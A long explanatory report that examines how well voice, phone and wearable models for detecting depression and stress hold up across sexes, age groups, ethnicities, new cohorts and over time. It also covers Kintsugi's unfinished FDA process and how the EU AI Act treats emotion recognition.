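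Staff would also have to record each patient's sex and choose a threshold for people who are neither male nor female or prefer not to answer, who made up about 3% of the held-out set, too few for a threshold of their own. Setting thresholds by age and ethnicity as well would divide the sample into even smaller groups. The PHQ-9 may also work differently for men. If depressed men tend to understate their symptoms on it, some of the men counted as false alarms are actually depressed, and a threshold chosen to match the questionnaire would repeat its error.

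Using a single threshold for everyone is also a choice, and in this study it missed a much larger share of depressed men than of depressed women. Kintsugi's paper gives one operating point per group and no AUC. Developers could at least publish results at several thresholds for each group, so that clinics could compare them.

### Age and ethnicity

As with men, the software missed more cases among people aged 60 and over and raised fewer false alarms. But only about 120 of these older people were depressed, so the interval for sensitivity is wide, from 54.3% to 71.9%. The software could be nearly as sensitive for older people as for younger ones, or it could miss almost half of those with depression. Mazur and colleagues suspect that the vocal signs of depression change with age and suggest that developers might build age-specific tools.

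The table shows no sign that the software works worse for ethnic minorities. All three minority groups have a higher sum than white participants. The largest difference is in sensitivity, which was 9.6 points higher for Hispanic than for white participants (interval roughly 2 to 17 points). This probably overstates the real difference, because it is the largest of several. The intervals are also wide enough that a meaningful disadvantage is still possible. For example, sensitivity for Black participants could be as low as 64%.

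The table has no separate results for Native Americans, who made up about 1% of the sample, or for people with a particular accent, first language or physical illness. Everyone spoke English, and Mazur and colleagues did not ask about other illnesses, some of which affect the voice. Tenajas and Miraut warn that a voice tool that works in Castilian Spanish may perform differently in Catalan, Basque or Galician.

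### Audits of other models

Other audits also find differences between the sexes, but not always in the same direction. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) describes a speech-emotion model that did worse on women, scoring 28.6 for women and 44.8 for men on a measure related to macro recall in an in-house test set. The researchers attribute this partly to the training data, which contained more men. By contrast, *CO-VADA* (2025) cites earlier work in which speech-emotion models had a higher macro F1 for women. A clinic therefore can't predict whether a new model will work better for women or men.

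Results for models that infer depression also conflict. In *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, Estevez, Ortega and colleagues (2026) trained simple models on a mixture of DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC interviews. They divided each model's errors by the errors made when everyone is given the more common label, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than giving everyone that label. Their best model scored 0.40 for men and 0.64 for women. These scores seem to contradict Kintsugi's results, though the two are hard to compare because the measure combines missed cases and false alarms, and Kintsugi's gap appeared only when these were counted separately.

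The test set was also tiny, with 30 men and 24 women. The scores correspond to about three errors among the men and six among the women. In the youngest group, the women's score was twice the men's (0.67 against 0.33), but these scores are consistent with two errors among six women and one among seven men. Estevez and colleagues warn that such small groups may produce misleading gaps. Their model was also the best of 15 combinations on these same 54 people, so its overall accuracy of 82% is probably an overestimate.

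With larger samples, the differences between the sexes can be small. In the blind set of insurance calls, Karlin and colleagues found a concordance of 0.53 for women and 0.54 for men. Concordance falls when a model's scores are consistently too low, so these figures give no sign that the model underrated men, as Kintsugi Voice may have done. *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models* (2024), which tested a model based on people's words, reports very similar performance for women and men in its general-population sample. That model did worse for Hispanic speakers than for other ethnic groups, whereas Kintsugi Voice had its highest sensitivity among Hispanic participants. Because the two models use different information, an audit of one is a poor guide to the other.

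Ethnicity is also a rough substitute for accent, which affects speech software more directly. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two commercial voice models, including OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, on identical texts in different voices. The models answered 93.8% and 94.6% of comprehension questions correctly when the voice had a General American accent, but 88.1% and 89.8% when it had a Mandarin accent, so the error rate nearly doubled. They were also five to six points better at recognising expressiveness in female voices. The comprehension test did not involve emotion, but a depression model that relies on a transcript could lose accuracy in the same way if the software mistranscribed a patient's words.

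### The open model's test figures

DAM's model card gives no accuracy figures. It includes code for calculating them and a claim that a broad range of accents in the data makes the model robust. It also lists possible accent-related biases as a limitation, but has no results by accent to show whether they exist.

Abramenko and colleagues report that DAM's sensitivity and specificity were both 71.1% on 5,353 held-out people, averaged over PHQ-9 cut-offs of 10 and 15. This looks no better than Kintsugi Voice's 71.3% and 73.5%, but DAM's figures include everyone, with no one left undecided. If DAM's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in depressed and non-depressed people, leaving the middle fifth undecided would raise both figures to about 75%. The comparison is still rough, because the two tests were evaluated on different people and DAM's figures include the higher cut-off.

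A clinic might not achieve 71.1% even with identical patients because the researchers, like Karlin and colleagues, chose the threshold using the test-set scores. The result is also in-domain because the test and training participants came from the same data collection. Among the pregnant women Wiley and colleagues studied, DAM's AUC ranged from chance to 0.645, depending on the questionnaire.

The paper reports no results by sex, age or ethnicity, but Kintsugi has published data for an audit in *dam-dataset*. It includes DAM's scores for the validation and test recordings, along with each speaker's answers to every PHQ-9 question, age, sex, ethnicity, income and preferred language. An outside researcher could choose separate thresholds for women and men on the validation set and check them on the test set. The groups are also larger than in the earlier study of Kintsugi Voice. The full test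 set included about 2,200 men and 950 Hispanic people, compared with about 1,240 and 340 in the earlier held-out set.

The published data leave out the audio to protect privacy, so researchers can't check the scores by running DAM themselves. The data also leave out recordings with less than 30 seconds of speech, so an audit of the data could not show whether depressed people are more likely to get no result.

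## Wearable and phone models that follow a patient over time

Kintsugi's volunteers each made one recording, so the test could only show how well the software told depressed people from everyone else. A clinic monitoring patients it has already diagnosed needs to know when one of them is getting worse. For that, the model has to detect change within one person, and a good score for telling people apart is no evidence that it can.

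Phones and wearables suit long-term monitoring because they collect data all day without effort from the patient. A phone can log location, movement and screen use. A watch or wristband can add sleep, heart rate and sometimes skin conductance, which rises as the sweat glands become more active.

### Three patients and six missed weeks

In this hypothetical example, a clinic follows three patients for ten weeks. Each fills in the PHQ-9 every week and has a two-week relapse in which the score rises by 5 points.

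| Patient | Score in eight usual weeks | Score in two relapse weeks | Model's prediction, every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 11 | 16 | 12 |
| C | 18 | 23 | 19 |

The model recognises each patient's habits and always predicts that patient's average. Its predictions are off by only 1.6 points on average and correlate with the true scores at 0.94. If the label is a score of 10 or more, the model is right in all 30 weeks, because patient A's score never reaches 10 and the scores of patients B and C never drop below it. But the model misses all six relapse weeks because its prediction for each patient never changes.

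A model that predicts a patient's usual score every week can still have a high correlation with the actual scores, because patients differ from one another far more than any of them varies. Subtracting each patient's own average from both the scores and the predictions reveals the problem, since the model's predictions become zero in every week. Another check is to compare the model with a baseline that repeats the patient's usual score, which this model would only tie.

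Conversely, a model that measured only how much less than usual a patient had slept might detect every relapse and still not show which of the three patients was the most depressed.

### GLOBEM: new years and new universities

*GLOBEM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether depression models based on phone and wearable data still work in another year or at another university. It pooled data on 534 students from two US universities, each of which had followed students for ten weeks in the spring of 2018 and again in 2019. Their phones logged location and screen use, and either the phone or a Fitbit measured activity and sleep.

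The label came from a short weekly questionnaire, usually the PHQ-4, which covers depression and anxiety. For one of the four datasets, the researchers inferred the label from two questions about mood. The models used the previous four weeks of data to predict whether a student had at least mild symptoms. This is a much milder outcome than a relapse in a patient.

The researchers rebuilt nine published algorithms and retrained them on the new data, so they were testing each method rather than a finished model. Three algorithms designed for frequent predictions had originally scored between 0.76 and 0.81, on slightly different measures. On the new students, their macro recall was about 0.51, barely above chance. Some of the original sensors were missing, but one of the three had all its original inputs and did no better. The best of the nine scored 0.593 on held-out students from the same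 dataset, and 0.520 when trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth.

Xu and colleagues also tested 17 deep-learning models, including two of their own. The table gives the highest AUC among the 26 models in each test.

| Trained on | Tested on | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Three datasets | The fourth dataset | 0.575 |
| One university | The other university | 0.531 |
| One year | The other year | 0.542 |
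| Students who took part twice, in one year | The same students, in the other year | 0.616 |

Choosing the best of 26 models inflates the results in every row. The researchers conclude from the last row that differences between individuals, more than changes over time, are the main obstacle. That is plausible, but the 0.616 doesn't show that a model can follow a student over time. Someone who is depressed one spring is more likely than others to be depressed the next, so a model could beat chance by recognising the 81 students who took part twice.

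A simple classifier trained on ten examples from each of 534 students correctly identified which student a new example came from 87.4% of the time. Successive examples cover overlapping four-week periods, which probably made the task easier.

The end-of-term results also suggest that the algorithms mainly picked up stable differences between students. The best algorithm predicted the result of a questionnaire given at the end of the ten weeks with a macro recall of 0.749, compared with 0.593 for the weekly results. Each student had only one end-of-term label, so this task consisted entirely of telling students apart. The questionnaires and time periods also partly differed, so the comparison is not conclusive.

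A companion paper, *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), extends the records of one of the universities to four years and 497 students. The researchers trained models on the first 80% of each student's data and tested them on the rest. The best algorithm had a macro recall of 0.691, but it scored 0.502 on a year left out of training. It scored only 0.494 even when they trained it on returning students in one year and tested it on the same students in another, so it had apparently learned how each student behaved during one term.

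The pandemic accounts for some of this, since students' daily steps fell by nearly half in 2020 and 2021, but it can't explain the poor results in the first paper, whose data end in 2019. Some links between behaviour and mood held in all four years. Students who slept less and unlocked their phones more at night had higher depression scores, but the correlations were too weak to predict much about an individual student.

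### Combined studies and more frequent questions

Training on several studies at once is one possible remedy. Adler, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction*, combined data from 61 people with schizophrenia or a related psychosis and 48 university students. Only the questions about sleep and stress were similar enough, and answered often enough, to use in both groups. Using 432 versions of the model, they compared, for each held-out person, training on the study that person belonged to with training on both studies.

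Adding the second study reduced errors in three of the four comparisons, but the gain was modest. In the most favourable case, predicting stress among the patients, 20% of the versions trained on both studies did significantly better than always predicting the average, compared with 6% of those trained on the patients alone. The best versions of each kind had similar errors. The training data always included other people from the held-out person's study, so the experiment didn't test how a model would perform in a study it hadn't been trained on.

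A weekly questionnaire can miss moods that last only a few hours. For *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) collected 53,139 answers from 282 Korean students who wore Fitbits. The students answered about seven times a day over roughly four weeks, in separate waves in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The best models' AUC, averaged over valence, arousal, stress and disturbance, was 0.598 for the same students later in the wave, 0.568 for new students in the same wave and 0.542 for a different wave.

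The 0.598 is the most relevant figure for monitoring. In that test, a "high" answer was one above the student's own median, so identifying the student would have helped the model little. The result therefore suggests that phone and watch data carry a faint signal of change. In the third wave, the only one with separate questions about specific emotions, the AUC was 0.673 for feeling angry and just 0.548 for feeling depressed.

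The other two tests used a median calculated across students, which is a different task, so the fall from 0.598 isn't purely a loss in transfer. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the lower score can't be attributed to the passage of time, because people, devices and procedures all changed between waves.

Results from patients have been somewhat more encouraging. In *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data*, researchers trained models on 195 people with depression and tested them on another 50. The models beat chance on 12 of 15 questions about topics such as mood, motivation and pleasure. Performance varied with demographics and the severity of depression. A model can also beat chance on new patients by detecting differences between patients as well as changes within each patient.

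*OAK-Mind* (2026) cites a finding that GPS-based predictions of depression did substantially worse in a large, varied sample than in a smaller student one. *PULSE* (2026) recommends separate evaluations for new populations, for people within one population and for personalised models. Researchers disagree about how widely a model must work before clinics can use it. *Beyond Detection* describes the case for building and validating models in narrower groups of patients. Patients in such groups would differ less from one another, but the GLOBEM results suggest that models need retesting a year later even on the same people.

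### Stress models outside the laboratory

Stress models usually rely on signals from the heart and skin, because stress tends to speed up the heart, change the variation in time between beats and increase sweating. Researchers commonly provoke stress in a laboratory with public speaking or mental arithmetic, and use a period of rest for comparison.

*Stressor Type Matters!* (Prajod, Mahesh and André, 2024) reviews several tests of models on datasets they were not trained on. In one, models trained on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, lost 15% to 30% of their performance when tested on data from optical pulse sensors, although participants in both datasets had done mental arithmetic. In another, training on one dataset and testing on a second gave an F1 score 12% to 14% lower than training on the second.

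Prajod and colleagues compared four laboratory datasets and concluded that models transfer well when the type of stress stays the same. The intensity of the stress and the brand of the device made little difference. The conclusion about stress type rests on a single contrasting dataset, SWELL-KW, in which 25 people did office work with email interruptions and tight deadlines. The participants didn't report high stress in any condition, so a model that detected none may have been right. The conclusion about devices is also narrow, because the researchers kept electrocardiograms and pulse data separate. They compared brands but not the two kinds of sensor, and the earlier study had found the loss between kinds of sensor.

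*FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) assembled 19 datasets of skin conductance and pulse, including recordings from daily life. Models trained on laboratory data reached an F1 of up to 0.76 on data from daily life and semi-realistic tasks, but only about 0.5 on other laboratory datasets. Models trained on daily-life data did better on laboratory datasets (up to 0.79) than on other daily-life datasets (up to 0.49).

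These figures are weak evidence that a laboratory model is ready for use in daily life. It would be odd if models really transferred better to an unfamiliar setting than to a familiar one. The figures are also the best results from several models and signals, and F1 depends on how common each class is. If 61% of recordings were labelled "high arousal", a program that always predicted "high" would have an F1 of 0.76 for that class.

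Outside the laboratory, many increases in heart rate are not caused by emotion. Climbing stairs speeds up the heart and causes sweating, much as stress does, and movement disturbs the sensor, especially an optical one. A model trained only to distinguish stress from sitting still might raise an alarm when a patient runs for a bus. Developers can use a motion sensor to exclude exercise, but this may also exclude pacing caused by agitation.

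Medication also changes the signal. Beta blockers slow the heart and blunt its response to stress. Tricyclic antidepressants can reduce sweating, which lowers skin conductance. If a patient started one of these drugs during a relapse, the model might classify her as calmer before she felt any better. A replacement watch that read five beats a minute higher would also make her seem tenser. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't account for health status.

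### Adjusting a model to one patient

Personal calibration means adjusting a model to a patient's own baseline, and is separate from the calibration of probabilities. Suppose one patient's heart beats 58 times a minute at rest and 75 when he is anxious, while another's beats 80 times at rest. An alarm set at 78 would never go off for the first patient and would go off all day for the second. Measuring each patient's rise above their resting rate solves this problem.

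The baseline has to come from data that would be available in real use. Prajod and colleagues generally used five minutes of resting data from each person. Singh and colleagues rescaled each person's measurements using that person's lowest and highest values. This works for a finished recording, but a clinic that is still monitoring a patient doesn't yet know her highest value.

Rescaling can remove many of the differences between people and studies. In the first GLOBEM paper, a classifier trained on 50 students identified which of the four datasets new students came from 96.8% of the time before rescaling and 67.8% after. But people with similar data may still differ in how they feel. When Adler and colleagues trained only on the examples most similar to each held-out person's data, predictions improved only for stress among the patients. Using a person's own labels can help more, as it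 did for valence in Pandilova and colleagues' EEG experiment.

A model calibrated to a patient's baseline needs its own validation because the baseline can be wrong. If a patient joins during an episode of depression, her baseline will reflect her illness, and the model may raise an alarm when she recovers. Continually updating the baseline can hide gradual worsening. Suppose a patient's PHQ-9 score rises by one point a week and the clinic compares it with her average over the previous four weeks. The difference is always 2.5 points, so an alarm set at a difference of 5 would never go off, even after her score had risen by 10.

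A fair test would calibrate the model on each new patient's first few weeks, fix the rule for any later updates, and score the model on the weeks that follow. It should also compare the model with the baseline from the three-patient example, because a personalised model that only predicts each patient's usual score can look very accurate.

### Missing data as a sign of illness

A patient who is becoming unwell may stop charging her watch or answering questions. Suppose a clinic has records for 50 well weeks and 10 relapse weeks, and the watch was off during 2 of the well weeks and 6 of the relapse weeks. The model detects 3 of the 4 relapse weeks for which it has data, a sensitivity of 75%, but its sensitivity across all 10 relapse weeks is only 30%. If a nurse also phoned whenever the data stopped, the clinic would find 9 of the 10 and make two unnecessary calls.

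Common ways of cleaning data can hide this problem. The first GLOBEM paper excluded students with more than 75% of their sensor data missing and filled the remaining gaps with median values, which makes a missing day look like an ordinary one. The EmoPhone researchers recruited 328 participants across the three waves and kept the 297 who had answered often enough and had enough sensor data. Such exclusions are reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a clinic can't exclude a patient because she has stopped answering.

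Adler and colleagues gave their model the number of missing days as an input because they were concerned that filling the gaps would pull the data towards common values and hide changes in a patient's health. In *Predicting Emotional States Using Behavioral Markers Derived From Passively Sensed Data*, Sükei, Norbury and colleagues (2021) argue that the clinical value of such tools depends on how well they handle missing data.

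A gap in the data can mean different things in different settings. Batteries run down, uploads fail, and some people take off a watch because they feel well and are tired of being monitored. One university in GLOBEM paid students up to $245 depending on how fully they took part. Unpaid patients will probably leave more gaps for ordinary reasons, so a model that has learned to treat gaps as a warning sign could raise many more false alarms.

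### The VOICE-DEP design

Voice studies are also starting to follow patients over time. *The VOICE-DEP study protocol* (Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study at a Spanish university hospital that will record 25 patients with moderate or severe depression at the start and after 30, 60, 90 and 120 days. Fifty healthy volunteers will be recorded once. At every visit, a clinician will rate the patient on the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), and the patient will fill in the PHQ-9.

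The researchers will keep all of a patient's recordings on the same side of any train-test split. They will also examine whether a patient's voice changes along with her MADRS score, mainly using a mixed-effects model that gives each patient a separate starting level. This model alone doesn't fully separate change within patients from differences between them, because patients who are more ill throughout can still influence the estimated relationship. The protocol also allows for comparing changes in voice with changes in score, which addresses this problem directly.

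The design has other limitations. The recording is of the clinician's MADRS interview, so a model that analyses the words will have the patient's answers to the scale's questions. Healthy volunteers make only one recording, so the study can't measure how much a healthy voice varies from month to month, which a clinic would need to know before setting an alarm threshold. Because the patients join while ill and most will presumably be receiving treatment, the study may observe more recoveries than relapses. Treatment could also change the voice directly, and Zabalza-Zudaire and colleagues say they can't fully separate the two effects.

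The main analysis requires two minutes of speech, which could exclude some of the most depressed patients, as could DAM's 30-second minimum. The researchers plan to report how often data are missing and why, and they won't fill the gaps with estimates.

Recruitment began in May 2026, and the final report is due in September 2028. The team will build its models from these recordings, so even if the results are good, the finished model would need to be tested on new patients.

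## What regulators ask for: Kintsugi at the FDA and the EU AI Act

A company needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a depression test to American clinics as a medical device. Kintsugi worked towards this for about four years and closed in February 2026 without getting it. The company registered its trials and presented slides to an FDA advisory committee, so outsiders can see much of what the agency asked for.

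### Four meetings

Kintsugi chose the De Novo route, which is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. Before filing, a company can ask the FDA for advice in pre-submission meetings. Kintsugi's slide deck, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, lists four of these meetings, each an hour long.

| Year | Subjects |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Whether De Novo was the right route; the reference standard |
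| 2023 | The intended use; the reference standard again; pilot results; design of the pivotal (main) trial |
| 2024 | Minimum sensitivity and specificity; the statistical analysis plan; how to adjudicate diagnoses |
| 2025 | Clinical utility; design of the precision and human factors studies |

A precision study tests whether a device gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement, and a human factors study tests whether the intended users can operate it and understand its output. A good AUC doesn't show that a device is repeatable or usable in these ways.

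### The trials against clinical interviews

Kintsugi registered three trials, all with a SCID-5 interview as the reference standard. The first, which Kintsugi (2022) registered two days before it started, was a pilot with 132 people in California. Each participant had a video interview with a psychiatrist and filled in the PHQ-9 and an anxiety questionnaire, in random order. The model then analysed the audio of the interview. This was a weakness, as in VOICE-DEP, because the conversation is about symptoms. The pilot finished in July 2023.

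In the second pilot, for up to 500 people, Kintsugi avoided the problem by having participants record answers to three prompts of their choice on the day of the interview. The model analysed those recordings.

The pivotal trial began in March 2025 and aimed to enroll up to 1,000 adults across the United States, excluding anyone who had been in an earlier Kintsugi study. Kintsugi (2025) set the performance target in advance. The lower confidence bounds for both sensitivity and specificity had to reach 70%, counting only people whose diagnosis the clinicians were highly confident about and for whom the software gave a result. If 200 of 1,000 diagnoses were uncertain and the software gave no result for 35% of the other 800 people, 520 would count. If half of those were depressed, the software would have to detect about 75% of the 260 for the lower bound on sensitivity to reach 70%. The company's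 published sensitivity against the PHQ-9, 71.3% with a lower bound of 69.0%, would have just missed the target.

For its broader secondary outcomes, Kintsugi planned to report accuracy for all adjudicated participants, results by age, race and ethnicity, and the share of people without a result. A clinic could have used these to judge how much the exclusions inflated the main figure. The trial excluded heavy smokers and people with a history of stroke, dementia, Parkinson's disease or voice disorders, so it would have provided no evidence about them. If Kintsugi froze the model beforehand, the trial was a prospective external validation against a diagnosis, though it tested volunteers at home rather than patients in a waiting room.

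The slides describe the software as "validated" in the pivotal study but don't give the study's sensitivity or specificity. The registry entry has no results, and Kintsugi last updated it in April 2025, when the trial was still recruiting. The model card for DAM, which the company released later, doesn't mention the SCID-5. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the software met the 70% target.

### Where the kappa of 0.28 comes from

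In the slides, Kintsugi argues that regulators should not expect near-perfect accuracy, because the reference standard, the SCID-5, is unreliable. It reports a kappa of 0.28 for the SCID-5 and says that even a perfect model would then have lower bounds of only 75% for sensitivity and specificity.

The slides omit the calculation, but a simple one gives nearly the same figure. Suppose that half the participants are depressed and that each clinician is right with probability *a*, independently of other clinicians. Two clinicians then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², and chance agreement is 0.5, so

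κ = (2a − 1)²

With a kappa of 0.28, *a* is 0.76. A model that was always right would agree with the clinician only 76% of the time, and the clinician's mistakes would count as the model's errors. If 76% were the true maximum, a lower bound of 70% would be very hard to meet.

The reasoning is sound, but 0.28 is probably not a figure for the SCID-5. The slides give no source for it, but it matches the pooled kappa for major depression in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), which tested how often two clinicians independently reached the same diagnosis. The clinicians used their usual interviews and then filled in a checklist of criteria, rather than using a structured interview such as the SCID-5, which is designed to make diagnoses more consistent. The trials also did not screen out patients with several disorders or an unclear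 presentation. Kappa for major depression ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 across four sites.

Some of the disagreement may reflect real changes in patients' symptoms rather than error, because the two clinicians saw each patient on separate occasions. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of depression can fluctuate over several weeks.

Evidence on the SCID-5 is mixed. Shabani, Masoumian and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric properties of Structured Clinical Interview for DSM‐5 Disorders*, tested it on 245 psychiatric patients in Tehran. For depressive disorders, its kappa with psychiatrists' diagnoses was 0.69, which would raise the ceiling in the calculation above to about 92%. Two interviewers who attended the same interview almost always agreed (0.95 on phi, a correlation between yes-or-no results). But when an interviewer saw patients again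 7 to 10 days later, phi was only 0.40, much closer to Kintsugi's number. Treatment may have changed some patients in the meantime, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because phi was also only 0.51 for schizophrenia and related disorders, which rarely disappear in ten days.

Kintsugi's design avoided part of this problem. The registry lists every outcome of the pivotal trial under day 1, so a patient's mood had little time to change between recording and interview. The main result also left out the doubtful diagnoses. The ceiling for that trial was probably higher than 76%, and the company could have measured it by having a second clinician independently interview some participants.

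### The 35% without a result

Kintsugi also defends leaving 35% of patients without a result. Fewer than 4% of US primary care visits include mental health screening, so the company describes giving the other 65% a result as a 15-fold increase in screening.

The arithmetic is roughly right, but it counts incorrect results as well as correct ones. Suppose that 86 of 1,000 patients are depressed and that the software has a sensitivity and specificity of 75% among the people it classifies. If undecided results are equally common in both groups, it will find 42 of the 86, wrongly clear 14 and leave 30 undecided, while raising about 149 false alarms. Screening 4% of patients with a questionnaire would find about three of the 86. The software is clearly better than that, but only if a clinic that lacks time for a questionnaire can follow up the 191 flagged patients and the 350 undecided ones. A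 clinic that already gives everyone the PHQ-9 would gain nothing from the higher coverage.

### Filed, refused or delayed

Accounts of Kintsugi's closure disagree about how far the company got in the FDA process. AI Directory dates the announcement to 11 February 2026 and blames delays in FDA clearance, which suggests that the agency had an application to review. The slides also refer to "its FDA De Novo submission". But *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, reports that the company never got to file. *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (Hart, 2026), in The Verge, says the money ran out while Kintsugi was "waiting for its final submission".

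The costs also suggest that the application was unfinished. According to Nico's *4 Years in Limbo*, founder Grace Chang said the company had spent more than $16 million on the FDA process and needed another $1 million to $4 million to finish. None of these accounts mentions a refusal. Most likely, Kintsugi held its pre-submission meetings but never filed the De Novo request, so the FDA had no completed application to reject or delay. The FDA's public database can't confirm this because the agency doesn't normally publish pending or declined requests.

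One interpretation is that the FDA was too slow. Chang told Hart that the company spent a lot of time teaching the FDA about AI, and government shutdowns slowed the process further. Four hours of meetings in four years is also very little if each round of studies had to wait for the next meeting. Hart adds that the rules suit devices with a fixed design, such as hip implants, and can force a developer to freeze a model that it would otherwise keep improving. The FDA can now approve some updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

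Innolitics, which sells advice to companies in this position, thinks the FDA demands too much evidence before sale. It wants a smaller study first and continuous monitoring afterwards, which could reveal that a model fails on new kinds of patient or gets worse over time. This is a fair criticism of one-off trials. But monitoring can measure missed cases only if someone also diagnoses patients whom the software has cleared, which seldom happens in ordinary care.

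The other reading is that the evidence was unfinished. The pivotal trial began less than a year before the company closed. In 2025, Kintsugi was still discussing how to design the precision and human factors studies, and no pivotal results are public. Slow feedback may have caused some of this, but outsiders cannot tell how much without the meeting minutes. Still, the FDA's questions were reasonable, and Kintsugi would have needed a trial even with earlier advice.

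Some critics think the FDA asks for too little. In *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee*, Zuckerman argues that De Novo devices should need randomised controlled trials, because depression comes and goes without treatment. Kintsugi's trial had a single group, in which everyone got both the software and the interview. That is enough to measure sensitivity and specificity, but a comparison group is needed to show that patients end up better off when their doctors use the software.

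### The released model

In the closure letter, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang presented the release of the company's work as a $30 million gift to mental health. Kintsugi did not release its technology for detecting synthetic voices, partly for security reasons.

The release doesn't give other companies a faster way through FDA review. Nicholas Cummins, who studies speech analysis at King's College London, told Hart that open releases often lack the detailed record of training, validation and safety testing that regulators expect. He thought companies would more likely use the model as a starting point and add their own data and validation. Hart also writes that employers or insurers might use the model on people without clinical safeguards, but Chang thinks underuse is the more realistic risk.

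### Device or wellness product in the United States

A US company can avoid most of these demands by changing what it claims. US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. Under its guidance on general wellness products, revised in January 2026, the FDA leaves low-risk products alone if their claims concern only general health, such as managing stress or sleeping better. An app that rates the "stress" in a voice may therefore not need FDA review, but the same model needs it if sold as a screen for depression. Changing the claim doesn't make the model more accurate, and a worried user may still read "high stress" as a sign of illness.

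A second exemption covers some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse a pattern or signal from a signal-acquisition system, and the clinician must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendation. A neural network that turns a recording into a depression score is unlikely to meet either condition.

Innolitics praises Kintsugi for not trying to avoid FDA review through the wellness label, the decision-support exemption or a disclaimer that the product is not for diagnosis. However, the company supplied clinics before it had clearance. Healthie, a software platform for health practices, offered Kintsugi's depression models to its customers, and the slides quote a behavioural-health company that used them. Zuckerman wants the FDA to regulate wellness products that measure symptoms, which would narrow the gap between them and medical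 devices.

The FDA has authorised some mental-health software, including aids for assessing ADHD and diagnosing autism, according to an FDA meeting summary. But Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, counted 1,614 devices on the agency's list of AI-enabled products in September and found no generative product for a mental-health condition among them. Moen, writing for an app company, also found no public FDA action specific to such products since a committee meeting in November 2025. In August, though, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative-AI devices in general, asking for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

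### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates emotion recognition even in products that make no medical claim. Article 3 defines an emotion-recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which includes measurements of the face, voice and other bodily or behavioural characteristics. Software that analyses only a transcript falls outside the definition.

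The recitals, which explain how to interpret the Act, list emotions such as happiness, sadness and anger, and exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. They also exclude detecting a smile or a raised voice, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A speech model that labels a patient "sad" is therefore covered, but a camera that scores pain is not, although it may be regulated as a medical device. Depression is less clear because it is a diagnosis, not an emotion. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices suggest a broad interpretation, since they treat detecting depression at work as banned.

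That ban, which has applied since February 2025, covers systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission reads the exception narrowly. It can cover a certified medical device used for treatment, but not general stress monitoring or a system that looks for burnout among staff. Nico suggests that Kintsugi could have earned money from mental-health screening for employers while it waited for the FDA, but that business would probably have been illegal in the EU.

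The ban doesn't stop a hospital from analysing patients' voices, because patients are neither its employees nor its students. If software scored a phone call between a patient and a nurse, the Act would allow it to infer the patient's mood under certain conditions, but not to infer the nurse's mood for the employer.

Emotion-recognition systems that are not banned are generally high-risk under the Act. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is also high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document their systems, keep logs, allow human oversight and state the systems' accuracy in the instructions. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give performance for particular groups of people. Training and testing data must be sufficiently representative and reflect the setting where the system is meant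 to be used, as far as the system's purpose requires.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists directly, including emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). A voice test for depression could belong to both groups, so its developer would be wise to plan for the earlier date. Separately, clinics and other organisations that use emotion recognition must tell people they are exposed to it.

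### Clinical evidence, and external validation by name

Until then, the evidence requirements for a clinical product in the EU come mainly from the Medical Device Regulation. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally in class IIa or higher, so a notified body (an independent organisation) has to assess it before sale. The manufacturer must justify how much clinical evidence it has, show that the device works under normal conditions of use, and keep collecting data after launch.

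Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (2020) divides the evidence for software into three parts. For a voice test, the manufacturer would have to show that the voice is associated with depression, that the software measures it correctly and reliably, and that the output identifies depression in the intended patients and setting. Menne and colleagues' results show why each part needs its own evidence. Pauses were associated with depression at both of their clinics, but the speech model they trained in Aachen was of little use in Oldenburg.

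None of these laws requires external validation by name. The AI Act defines "validation data" as data for evaluating and tuning a model during development, which developers may take from the training set. Its "testing data" must provide an independent evaluation, but the definition doesn't require data from another hospital or population. The Medical Device Regulation requires sufficient clinical evidence, and US law requires reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. Both leave the choice of study largely to the developer and the reviewer.

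The FDA comes closest to asking for external validation in the machine-learning principles it published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021. The three regulators ask developers to keep test data independent of training data and to consider whether shared patients, equipment or sites could link the two. The principles aren't binding, so a clinic can't assume that an authorised model has passed a test at a second site. It has to look up which patients, sites and reference standard the authorisation was based on.

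## Designing external cohorts, prospective studies and subgroup audits

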